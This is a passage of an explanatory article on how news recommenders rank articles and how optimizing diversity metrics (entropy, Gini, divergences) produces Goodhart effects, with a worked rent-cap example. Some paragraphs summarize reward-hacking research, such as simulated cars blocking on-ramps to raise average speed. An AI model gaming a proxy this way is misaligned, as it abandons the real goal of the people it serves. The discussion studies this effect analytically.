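# Goodhart effects when news recommenders optimize diversity metrics

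## How news recommenders rank articles and how their diversity is scored

A news recommender is a system that chooses and orders articles for a reader. It may fill the front page of a newspaper's website, the box of related stories under an article, or a personal feed in an app. Publishers use these systems because they publish far more than anyone can read. Vrijenhoek (2026) notes in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* that the BBC publishes around 200 items a day. Spending one minute on each would take a reader more than three hours.

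Most news recommenders optimize for engagement, mainly clicks. A recommender that learns from past clicks tends to offer more of the same, and by 2001 researchers were already complaining of monotonous lists. They proposed optimizing for diversity as well. A monotonous list of films or music is mostly a nuisance, but news also influences how people vote and argue. Editors and media scholars therefore care about viewpoint exposure, which is the range of positions on a public question that a reader sees, and in what proportions.

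Viewpoint exposure is hard to measure. Engineers can more easily count topic labels or mentions of each party, or measure the distance between two texts. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. When a system optimizes a proxy, the score can rise while viewpoint exposure stays flat or gets worse. This is a Goodhart effect, in which optimizing a proxy weakens its link to the goal. How it arises depends on how the recommender builds a page and what the diversity scores measure.

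### From the pool to the page

News recommenders select from a candidate pool, the articles available at a given moment, which some authors call the supply. A single publisher's pool is small enough for software to score every article. Large platforms start from millions of items, so they filter before scoring. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) describes the usual sequence on these platforms, in which a retrieval stage cuts the pool to a manageable list, a ranking stage scores that list, and a reranking stage adjusts the result. Most public news datasets contain only articles that have already passed retrieval, so experiments on them are limited to the range of viewpoints left after that filtering.

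The relevance model then scores each article for the reader, usually by estimating how likely they are to click on it. Content-based models compare an article with what the reader has read before. Collaborative filtering uses the clicks of readers with similar histories, and recent neural models often combine the two approaches. Developers train these models on logs of which articles a site showed and which ones readers opened. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) describes one widely used public log, Microsoft's MIND dataset, which covers a million MSN News users over six weeks in late 2019. News is hard to learn from in this way because each article is worth recommending for only a short time, and most visitors to a news site never log in, so their reading histories are short.

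Training on clicks also leaves much of what appears on the page to chance. When Vrijenhoek trained standard models on MIND, one favoured sport and another almost always put food and recipes among its top three articles, though no editor had asked for either.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation*, sort diversification methods by whether they act before training (changing the data), during training (adding diversity to what the model learns to maximize) or after training (reranking). A reranker reorders or replaces items in a list already ranked by predicted relevance. Because it works on finished scores, it can be used with any relevance model. Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Informfully Recommenders*, built an open-source research framework that keeps reranking separate from relevance scoring. It stores the pool, the candidate list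 and the final list as separate files, so a researcher can try several rerankers on one candidate list without running the relevance model again. The page's layout and number of slots then determine how much of the final list a reader sees.

### A pool of ten articles

Suppose a city is debating a cap on rents. A news page has five slots, and the pool holds ten articles.

| Article | Topic label | What it contains |
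|---|---|---|
| G1, G2, G3 | Housing | Three pieces that argue for the cap |
| O1 | Housing | Argues against the cap |
| H1 | Housing | Argues for public housing instead of a cap |
| Z | Housing | From a low-credibility site; says the cap is a secret plan to seize homes |
| S | Sport | A football report |
| W | Weather | A forecast |
| R | Food | A recipe |
| T | Technology | A phone review |

The goal is for readers to see the three serious positions on the cap: for it, against it, and for public housing instead. Z is also about the cap but contains no serious position. Of the 252 ways to choose five articles from ten, 31 include all three positions and leave Z out, so a page drawn at random meets the goal about one time in eight.

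A relevance model may produce a less diverse page than random selection would. If most of the site's readers like the cap, a model trained on their clicks could well rank G1, G2, G3, S and W highest, and that page would include only one of the three positions.

### The reranking objective

Most rerankers look for the page with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × relevance + λ × diversity

where relevance is typically the sum of the relevance model's scores for the chosen articles, and diversity is one of the metrics described below. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the reranker leaves the relevance ranking alone, and at 1 it ignores relevance altogether. Authors differ on which term carries λ. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, write the objective as above, whereas Carraro and Bridge (2024), in *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by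 Re-ranking with Large Language Models*, attach λ to relevance, so a λ of 0.3 in one paper corresponds to 0.7 in the other. Where the metric is a divergence, for which lower is better, the plus sign becomes a minus. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses that form to balance types of content across the shelves of a recommendation page.

Finding the best page exactly means scoring every possible page. That is easy with ten articles, but a pool of 200 gives about 2.5 billion five-article pages, and a site has to choose while the reader waits. Nearly everyone therefore uses a greedy method. The reranker starts with an empty page and repeatedly adds the article that gives the highest objective value in combination with those already there, until the page is full. For 200 articles and five slots, this takes 990 evaluations.

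The oldest greedy rule still in common use is Maximal Marginal Relevance, or MMR, which dates from 1998. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, proposed it for document search, as a way to cut redundancy while keeping results relevant to the query. In MMR an article's diversity is minus its highest similarity to anything already on the page. Say G1 has the first slot, and compare two candidates for the second. G2 has relevance 0.9 and similarity 0.8 to G1. O1 has relevance 0.6 and similarity 0.4. With λ at 0.5, G2 scores 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 and O1 scores 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so O1 gets the slot. With λ at 0.2 the scores are 0.56 and 0.40, and G2 gets it. The switch comes at λ = 3/7, or about 0.43. (A full step scores all nine remaining articles, and nothing in the rule stops the football report from beating both.)

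The numbers in such a sum have to be on comparable scales, or λ no longer has a clear meaning. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) applies MMR to viewpoint diversity in news. It rescales the distances between articles on several aspects of how they frame an issue before adding them with weights. It also reranks only articles already known to be relevant to the topic, which would keep an article about football off a page about rents.

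Greedy selection has a performance guarantee when the objective is to match a list to a target distribution. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) recounts Steck's result that, for natural measures of similarity, this problem is submodular, meaning that an article adds less the more the list already contains. Greedy selection then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible similarity. So in practice, a reranker is fairly good at optimizing whatever diversity term it is given.

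### Three families of metric

Metrics in the simplest family count labels. Each article carries a label such as a topic, an outlet or a party, and the score depends on how evenly the page spreads over them. Shannon entropy measures this in bits:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the page with label k. The page G1, G2, G3, S, W has shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which gives 1.37 bits. The maximum for five slots is 2.32 bits, with a different label in each. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, runs the other way, with 0 for a perfectly even spread:

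Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2K²ē)

Here eᵢ is the number of articles with label i, K is the number of labels and ē is the average count. The same page has counts of 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 across the pool's five topics, which gives a Gini of 0.56.

Intra-list distance (ILD) needs no tally of labels. It is the average distance between all pairs of articles in the list:

ILD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

with the sum over every pair and n the number of articles. Everything depends on d. News systems often turn each text into a vector of numbers and take one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so that texts with similar wording lie close together. A cruder choice sets d to 0 for two articles with the same topic and 1 otherwise. On that version the page above has ten pairs, three of them at distance 0, and an ILD of 0.7. A high ILD is easy to come by if relevance does not matter. On a Danish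 news dataset, Heitz and colleagues measured a topic ILD of 0.842 for lists of 20 randomly chosen articles, against 0.740 to 0.794 for three neural recommenders. This is one reason why the reranking objective keeps a relevance term.

Both scores treat more spread as better. Metrics in the remaining family ask how far the page lies from a target distribution, which somebody has to choose. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual starting point:

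KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

with P the target and Q the page. It is zero when the two match. It becomes infinite when the page has nothing in a category that the target includes, and its value changes if P and Q trade places. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence repairs both faults by comparing each distribution with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

With base-2 logarithms, Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the target gives a third each to the three serious positions on the rent cap. On the page G1, G2, G3, S, W, the three articles about the cap all take one position, so Q is (1, 0, 0) and the JS divergence is 0.46. In their RADio metrics, Vrijenhoek and colleagues report the square root of JS, here 0.68, because the root is a true mathematical distance. RADio also applies a rank discount,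 which gives items further down the page less weight because readers are less likely to see them.

That calculation needs labels for positions, which real systems seldom have, so targets mostly concern something easier to extract. One common target is the reader's own history. If 60% of what someone reads is politics, 30% sport and 10% science, a calibrated list keeps roughly those proportions. According to the survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), most calibration studies follow a framework that Steck published in 2018. Editors can also set the target. Heitz and colleagues tested a target in which 15% of articles mention governing parties, 15% opposition parties, 15% both, 15% other parties and 40% none, along with a target for positive and negative tone.

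In their experiments, a greedy reranker that minimized KL divergence brought the Gini scores for party and tone to the best values possible under the target, for every combination of three news datasets and three neural relevance models. With one of the models on the Danish data, party Gini fell from 0.874 to 0.250, while topic Gini, which the target did not include, fell only from 0.832 to 0.828.

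### Why news has its own measures

ILD works for films, job candidates and telephones, but that generality is a drawback for news. As Vrijenhoek points out, the formula doesn't define what makes two articles different. It also doesn't set a right amount of difference, and it is calculated from the list alone, without regard to the day's events or what else the newsroom published. Media scholars use a different concept, normative diversity, which is based on what readers need from the news in order to take part in a democracy.

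Democratic theories disagree about what readers need. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) uses these theories to distinguish four kinds of recommender. Under the liberal model, people know best what they want to read, so a recommender should follow their preferences and respect their privacy. Watching mostly cat videos is acceptable as long as people choose freely and voters can find the main political issues at election time. Most existing recommenders resemble this model, more or less by accident. Under the participatory model, more is expected of citizens. The recommender shows the main political viewpoints in proportion to their presence in society and may nudge a heavy reader of celebrity news towards politics.

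Deliberative theorists want citizens to weigh opposing arguments, so a recommender should give viewpoints equal space regardless of popularity, preferably in a calm and rational tone. Critical theorists suspect that calm, rational debate favours those who already have power. Helberger only sketched a recommender based on the critical model, which would give prominence to marginalized voices and make room for anger and provocation. She doubted that one would appear under normal market conditions and concluded that no gold standard for diverse recommendation exists.

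Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned the four models into five measures. Calibration is how well a list matches the reader's habits in topic and difficulty. Fragmentation is the degree to which readers see different news stories. Activation concerns emotional tone. Representation covers which viewpoints appear, and alternative voices covers who expresses them, in particular whether people from minority groups appear. The original formulas had incompatible scales, one running from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to infinity. RADio later rewrote all five as divergences between the list and some point of comparison. The table gives the RADio values that fit each model, where "high" means a large divergence, not a good score.

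| Measure | Compared with | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | Reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, complexity | Reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | Other readers' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Candidate pool | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Candidate pool | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
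| Alternative voices | Candidate pool | – | Medium | – | High |

The representation entries bear most directly on the rent cap. Of the pool's five serious articles about it, three argue for the cap, one argues against it, and one argues for public housing. A reflective target copies those proportions, and the page G1, G2, G3, O1, H1 matches it exactly. An equal target gives each position a third, which one article per position achieves, with two slots left for something else. Inverting the pool's proportions gives a target of 1/7 for the cap and 3/7 for each of the other positions. The pool cannot supply this because it has only one article for each of those two, so the closest available page again has one article per position. The goal of showing readers the serious positions is closest to the deliberative model, though the reflective page also meets it.

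These measures target diversity more closely than ILD does, but they are still proxies. The RADio implementation measures activation by using a standard software tool to score the strength of a text's sentiment, whether positive or negative. It measures representation by which politicians and parties an article mentions, not by what the article argues. It counts a person as a minority voice if it recognizes their name but finds no matching Wikipedia page.

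Practitioners also disagree about what the measures should capture. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organization and a library, and asked each to pick a diverse set of five items from fifteen while thinking aloud. The participants' ideas of diversity varied greatly, and the researchers concluded that a standard definition is probably not achievable. The sample was small and the candidate sets limited what participants could bring up, so the interviews are weak evidence of which ideas are most common.

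RADio's developers offered it as a set of tools for evaluating recommenders and said it should not serve as a threshold or strict guideline. Vrijenhoek's list of follow-up work includes an algorithm by Li and colleagues that uses the metrics to optimize the recommender itself.

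## Poor measures and measures that optimization breaks

Once a reranker optimizes a diversity metric, a number that used to describe pages determines which pages readers get. Economists and social scientists had trouble with such numbers long before news recommenders existed. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart spoke about monetary targets, a policy of steering the economy by controlling the growth of the money supply. He suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He later called this a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

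The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people base social decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Soviet factories with targets for total weight made only their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, and those with targets for the number of items made the smallest. In Texarkana, contractors paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lost that value when scores became the goal.

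The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from neither man. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to Keith Hoskin and credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. The slogan omits a detail that Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*: Goodhart meant regularities that are real, not spurious, but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

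### Four forms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms of Goodhart effect.

| Form | What happens | News example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise in it | The page with the top diversity score owes part of its lead to labelling errors |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur only in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | A page gets the maximum number of "viewpoints" only by including a conspiracy theory |
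| Causal | Whoever runs the system changes the proxy without changing the goal | A newsroom splits the label "housing" into "rents" and "planning", so topic entropy rises while the articles stay the same |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | Publishers learn which labels win slots and tag their articles to match |

Regressional and extremal effects can arise just from a reranker selecting among existing pages. Causal and adversarial effects require someone to act on the articles, the labels or the system around them.

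Some people doubt that all four forms belong under one name. The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some merit, because a noisy measure can be just as noisy before anyone optimizes it, in which case optimization hasn't broken it. The regressional form is still the best place to begin, because every optimized proxy has it and the arithmetic is short.

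### What noise does to a high score

Suppose a page's diversity score is its value (the viewpoint exposure it really offers) plus independent noise. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, so a page at zero is average. The value has variance 1 and the noise has variance s. For normal variables, the expected value at score t is t multiplied by the covariance of value and score and divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is 1, because the noise has nothing to do with the value, and the variance of the score is 1 + s. Therefore

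E[value | score = t] = t / (1 + s)

With s = 1, a score of 3 implies an expected value of 1.5, and the other half of the score is, on average, noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, when the noise varies less than the goal, the same factor gives the average value of everything that scores above a high threshold.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to overcome, since anyone who knows the noise can correct for it with Bayes' rule. If every page is equally noisy, the correction shrinks all the scores without changing their order. It can change the order when some pages are harder to score than others. For example, a page with a score of 3 and a noise variance of 2 has an expected value of 1.0, while a page with a score of 2 and a noise variance of 0.5 has an expected value of 1.33, so a reranker that ignores the difference in noise picks the wrong page.

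Choosing among several pages produces the same overestimate even if the pages are equally good. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a 2006 calculation by Smith and Winkler. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of one. On average, the estimate for the option that looks best is 0.85 too high.

### Telling a poor measure from a broken one

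People confuse two failures when they discuss Goodhart effects in diversity metrics. A poor measure never tracked viewpoint exposure, while a broken measure tracked it in ordinary lists but stopped once a reranker chose lists to maximize the measure. A poor measure needs replacing whether or not anyone optimizes it, but a broken one may still be useful for monitoring or for gentler optimization.

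The literature review in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* covers several of the many potentially poor measures of news diversity. Different outlets can promote the same point of view, and different language can express the same perspective, so variety in outlets or language may not reflect variety in viewpoints.

Comparing how closely a metric tracks the goal on unoptimized and optimized pages shows whether the metric was poor from the start or optimization broke it. The rent-cap pool is small enough to make this comparison in full. A page meets the goal if it includes all three serious positions and leaves out Z, the conspiracy article. The two metrics are topic entropy and a count of distinct positions on the cap, produced by software that wrongly counts the secret plan described in Z as a separate position.

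| Metric | Score | Possible pages | Pages that meet the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy | 0 bits | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| Topic entropy | 0.72 bits | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Topic entropy | 1.37 bits | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| Topic entropy | 1.92 bits | 60 | 0 |
| Topic entropy | 2.32 bits | 6 | 0 |
| Position count | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| Position count | 2 | 114 | 0 |
| Position count | 3 | 99 | 31 (31%) |
| Position count | 4 | 15 | 0 |

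Topic entropy is a poor measure even without optimization, since its correlation with meeting the goal is −0.20 over all 252 pages. The position count has a correlation of +0.29, so a higher count is a good sign in unoptimized pages. But all 15 pages with the maximum count contain Z and none of them meets the goal, so optimizing for the count breaks it as a measure.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines the comparison for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Under its definition, a proxy must correlate with the goal under some baseline behaviour, and "reward hacking" occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the goal lower than the baseline did. Optimizing a measure that had no such correlation doesn't count as reward hacking, however bad the result. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help manage traffic. Average speed is a reasonable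 proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers optimized speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the true score, based on total commuting time, became about 25 times worse than the baseline. For a news site, the natural baseline is the page the relevance model would have produced without the reranker.

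A drop in correlation does not prove that the measure has broken, because correlation falls whenever one looks only at a narrow band of high scores. In the normal model with s = 1, the correlation is 0.71 over all pages and about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%, yet an extra point of score still brings half a point of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign and treat correlation as only a first check, to be used alongside the expected level of the goal. The test can also fail because ordinary lists contain few extreme scores. A random sample of 30 pages from the rent-cap pool would contain, on average, fewer than two with a position count of 4, and could easily miss the failure.

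### Does optimizing a diversity metric defeat its purpose?

The pessimistic argument has four steps.

1. A diversity metric is a proxy, so on some pages it overstates viewpoint exposure.
2. A reranker that maximizes the metric favours those pages.
3. As the reranker pushes the score higher, the overstatement grows until more score brings no more viewpoint exposure, or brings less.
4. Readers therefore end up with no wider a range of viewpoints than they would have had without the reranker, and perhaps a narrower one.

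The claim that every metric is a proxy is hard to dispute, and the regression formula shows why a reranker favours pages whose scores overstate their diversity. The effect of optimization depends on how the overstatement grows as scores rise. In the normal model it grows but never cancels the gain in diversity, because a fixed share of each extra point reflects real diversity.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the strength of the Goodhart effect depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If they follow a power law, huge errors are still rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. In that case, when the goal has a fixed maximum, stronger selection first improves the goal and then worsens it until it returns to its average without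 selection. This happens because a page can't get an enormous score through quality alone, so any page with such a score has an enormous error. In news, a garbled text that resembles nothing else in the pool could be an example.

That result is still milder than the argument's conclusion. If the errors are independent of the value, selecting pages above a threshold cannot make the expected value lower than that of a random page, because a better page is always at least as likely to clear the threshold. Readers can end up worse off than with a random page only if the errors are larger on worse pages. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example with this property in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. Z has the same property on a small scale, because the feature that makes it bad for readers also earns it an extra point.

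So the argument is valid for some metrics and pools, and its third step needs evidence each time. A high correlation in ordinary lists is weak evidence against the argument. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a toy recommender whose measure underestimated how far past recommendations shift a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. They present the simulation as suggestive, not compelling, evidence about real systems.

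### When mild optimization helps

Imperfect proxies often help, as the regression formula implies, since t/(1 + s) is positive for any positive score. In the rent-cap pool, a page drawn at random meets the goal 12% of the time. A reranker that chose at random among pages with a position count of at least 3 would meet it 27% of the time (31 of 114 eligible pages). Requiring a count of 4 reduces the rate to zero.

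The strength of optimization therefore matters a great deal, and a developer can vary it through λ, the weight on diversity. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plots the true goal against optimization pressure and measures the drop from its peak to its level at full pressure. A developer could plot the same curve for a reranker by having people judge the viewpoints on pages built at several values of λ. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, researchers generated several answers from a language model and kept the one a proxy ranked highest. Choosing among just four answers gave a significant boost in human preferences, and in tasks such as summarization, the true objective began to fall only at a strength equivalent to choosing among some 60,000. That figure can't be assumed to hold for news, where the proxies and their errors are different.

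The noisier a measure is, the less each step of optimizing it improves the real goal. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty for straying from baseline behaviour whose weight is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and goal at baseline. This factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, so the weaker proxy needs about twice the penalty weight. The relevance term in a reranking objective acts as a rough version of this penalty because it keeps the page close to what the relevance model would have chosen.

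The size of the pool has two opposite effects. A larger pool has more good pages to find, although the benefit tails off quickly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the rule that picking the top of N candidates raises the score roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), and that a share of the gain equal to the squared correlation is real. In the normal model with s = 1, the top-scoring page of 10 is on average 1.09 standard deviations better than a random page. For 100 pages the figure is 1.77, and for 1,000 it is 2.29. With noise four times as large the figures are 0.69, 1.12 and 1.45. (These assume independent pages, whereas real candidate pages share articles, so a real pool yields less.)

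A larger pool is also more likely to contain an article that breaks the metric. Without Z, the highest possible position count is 3, and only pages with all three serious positions reach it, so full optimization would always meet the goal. Adding Z to the pool is enough to make full optimization always fail.

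## Counting topics and sources

Topic entropy did badly in the rent-cap pool even before anyone optimized it, yet topic diversity dominates the literature on diverse news recommendation, according to *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025). Convenience probably explains much of this. MIND, the public log of MSN News, directly supplies only each article's title, category, subcategory and web address, as Vrijenhoek (2023) points out in *Do you MIND?*. In their study of Dutch practitioners, Vrijenhoek and colleagues warned that diversity may end up being defined by what data is available or easy to quantify rather than by what is desirable.

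### Three pages from one pool

Take three pages from the rent-cap pool:

| Page | Articles | Topic entropy | Topic Gini | Serious positions on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | G1, G2, G3, S, W | 1.37 bits | 0.56 | 1 |
| One of each | G1, S, W, R, T | 2.32 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Debate | G1, O1, H1, G2, S | 0.72 bits | 0.72 | 3 |

A low Gini means an even spread, so both metrics rank the one-of-each page first and the debate page last. Reranking the one-sided page into the one-of-each page raises entropy by 69%, to the maximum for five slots. This replaces two articles in favour of the cap with a recipe and a phone review, but readers still see only one position on the cap.

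A greedy reranker reaches the one-of-each page quickly. Suppose G1 has the first slot, λ is 0.5 and relevance is a click probability between 0 and 1. Adding O1 leaves topic entropy at 0, while adding the football report raises it to 1 bit. To win the second slot, O1 would need a click probability more than 1 higher than the football report's, which is impossible. If each slot goes to a new topic, the lead O1 needs over the next new-topic article shrinks to 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4 for the third, fourth and fifth slots, but these are still large gaps between articles relevant enough to be considered. At λ = 0.2 all four margins are a quarter of the size, and a popular opposing article has a real chance of winning a slot.

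The trade-off follows from a property of entropy. Label every article with both its topic and its position, and the entropy of the combined labels splits into two parts:

H(topic, position) = H(topic) + H(position | topic)

The last term is the average entropy of positions within each topic. The total entropy of a list of n articles is at most log₂ n bits, which is 2.32 for five articles. The debate page has 0.72 bits of topic entropy and 1.20 bits of position entropy. The one-of-each page has the maximum 2.32 bits of topic entropy, so its position entropy is zero.

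Longer lists ease the conflict. A list of twenty articles can have up to 4.32 bits of entropy, and an even spread over five topics uses 2.32 of them, which leaves room for four positions on each topic. But optimizing topic entropy doesn't encourage a recommender to use that room, because four articles in favour of the cap score the same as four articles with different positions. Many real slots are also short. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) studied the personal widget on the front page of *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial newspaper, which showed five articles at the time.

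### Token inclusion

Some systems use a simpler metric than entropy called a coverage count, which is the number of groups with at least one article in the list. A group counts as covered even if it has one article and the other groups have many, so token inclusion is enough to raise the count.

A list of twenty articles about the rent cap might contain eighteen that argue for it, one that argues against it and one that argues for public housing. Its coverage count is three, the same as for a list split seven, seven and six. Entropy over positions distinguishes the two lists, at 0.57 and 1.58 bits, so it guards against token articles better than the coverage count when a list is long and the labels are positions. It gives no protection on a five-slot page with topic labels, because the page with the highest entropy has one token article on each of five topics.

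The reranker also affects which article represents a missing group. It adds the group's article with the highest predicted relevance, so that the page loses as little relevance as possible. For a reader who never opens political stories, that may well be the one least like other political stories, such as photographs from a minister's wedding. The metric counts it the same as a report on the minister's budget. Any article labeled "housing" likewise counts equally, and on one of the six pages with maximum topic entropy, the only housing article is Z, the conspiracy piece.

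A single token article on a topic can still be useful. If a reader's page was all football, one housing article shows them a first position on a rent cap. The next article on the cap would introduce them to an opposing position, but it would not raise the coverage count.

### Who draws the categories

Entropy depends on a list of categories that somebody drew up, often for reasons unrelated to diversity. Scoring the same three pages under different labels produces a different winner each time:

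| Labels | One-sided | One of each | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, sport, weather, food, technology | 1.37 | **2.32** | 0.72 |
| Hard news, soft news | **0.97** | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Tenants, landlords, public housing, everything else | 0.97 | 0.72 | **1.92** |

Hard news usually means politics, the economy and finance, and soft news covers sport, celebrities, crime and service items such as the weather. The debate page scores highest under the last set of labels because those labels happen to match positions on the cap. A newsroom with detailed housing tags would get this benefit by chance, and its immigration tags might not provide it.

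Lu and colleagues found the same thing on a working site. For a month, they compared the recommender's top five articles for each of 115 readers with the five that editors highlighted on the front page. By newspaper section, the recommender's lists were more diverse, with an average pairwise distance of 0.74 against 0.60 for the editors' lists. By author, the editors' lists were more diverse, at 0.93 against 0.87, because the model relied heavily on readers' favourite authors. Gini and Shannon entropy gave consistent results, so in this study the choice of label mattered more than the choice of formula.

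MIND's categories favour soft news. Vrijenhoek counted them at several stages of the pipeline:

| Share of articles | Whole dataset | Lists shown to readers | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 30.5% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| Finance | 5.8% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Sport | 31.4% | 16.3% | 24.5% |
| Lifestyle | 4.4% | 17.1% | 17.8% |

Sport and lifestyle together get 42% of the clicks. Of the dataset's fourteen main categories, only news and finance are hard news. Movies, music, television and entertainment each have their own category, although together they make up about 4% of the articles. Politics, national news and world news are all labeled "news", and politics makes up 17% of that category, or about 5% of the dataset.

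A reranker that maximizes category entropy on an eight-slot MIND page fills it with eight different categories. At most two of these are hard news, so hard news gets at most 25% of the page. Two standard neural recommenders, trained only to predict clicks, already gave hard news 25% and 26% of their top eight places. If the reranker picked its eight categories uniformly at random, hard news would average 14% of the page, and one page in six would have none.

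A similar shift occurs in the data even without a diversity reranker. Vrijenhoek's category shares imply an entropy of 2.85 bits for the whole dataset and 3.33 bits for the lists that MSN showed. Hard news fell from 36% of the dataset to 30% of the lists. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how MSN chose those lists. MSN also aggregates stories from many publishers, and *EB-NeRD* (2024), which introduces a Danish dataset, cautions that findings from aggregators may not carry over to individual publishers.

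These figures also average over all readers. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of metrics, distinguishes the entropy of the available content from the entropy of what one user sees. If half of a site's readers got only sport and the other half only news, the site would have 1 bit of entropy even though each reader's page had zero.

### Measuring topics and viewpoints together

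A few experiments allow a comparison between topic breadth and something closer to viewpoint. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) studied frames, the angles from which articles present a subject, such as economics, morality or crime. A classifier gave each article one of fifteen frames, and the recommender could favour articles whose frames differed from those in the reader's history. On Portuguese and Danish data, exposure to frames that readers had not clicked before rose by up to 50%. The spread of categories and of emotional tone also rose, although the recommender was not explicitly instructed to increase either.

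Dattawad and colleagues present this as a bonus, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If frames and categories move together, some of the new frames probably come from new subjects. Someone who reads economic articles about housing can be shown an article about a robbery trial, which adds a new frame but no new information about housing.

*Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) measures political spread directly, using fourteen topics and five bias scores from −2 to 2. It sums a reader's probabilities of interacting with each score over all topics, then divides the entropy of the result by its maximum possible value. Because of this summing, a reader who sees only −2 articles on seven topics and only +2 articles on the other seven scores 0.43, the same as a reader who sees both kinds equally on every topic, although only the second reader sees two sides of any one topic.

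In experiments by Heitz and colleagues, a reranker evened out party mentions but barely changed topic spread, which suggests that the two can move almost independently. None of these studies raised topic entropy and then counted the positions readers saw. The case against topic counts therefore rests mostly on the arithmetic of short lists, an argument that is strong for five slots and weaker for fifty.

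Defenders of topic counts can reply that breadth has civic value of its own. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* collects arguments that a mix of political and non-political stories gives people a fuller picture of society, and that some entertainment makes a diverse recommender more enjoyable. Vrijenhoek cites research suggesting that soft news may lead to more active participation.

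How far the reply succeeds depends on the model of democracy. The liberal model supports breadth that readers want, since it serves their personal development, but gives no reason to press it on a contented football fan. The participatory model fits breadth best, but it favours nudges towards politics, and entropy scores a nudge from politics towards recipes just as highly. Deliberative theorists can't accept breadth as a substitute for opposing arguments on the same question, which the one-of-each page lacks. Critical theorists care most about who gets to speak, which topic labels don't record.

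Maximizing entropy also sets an equal target rather than a reflective one, without anyone discussing the choice. Every label gets the same space, so on MIND, movies get as much as all political, national and world news combined.

### Counting outlets

Source counts have the same weakness, and it is easier to see. News agencies such as the Associated Press (AP) sell one text to many outlets. If ten outlets carry the same agency story and a page links to all ten, the page has ten sources and an outlet entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten items, but the reader gets the same article ten times.

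Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News*, use a formula that separates the two cases. Let pᵢ be the distribution of outlet i's coverage over stories, wᵢ its share of all coverage, and p̄ the distribution for all outlets together. Then

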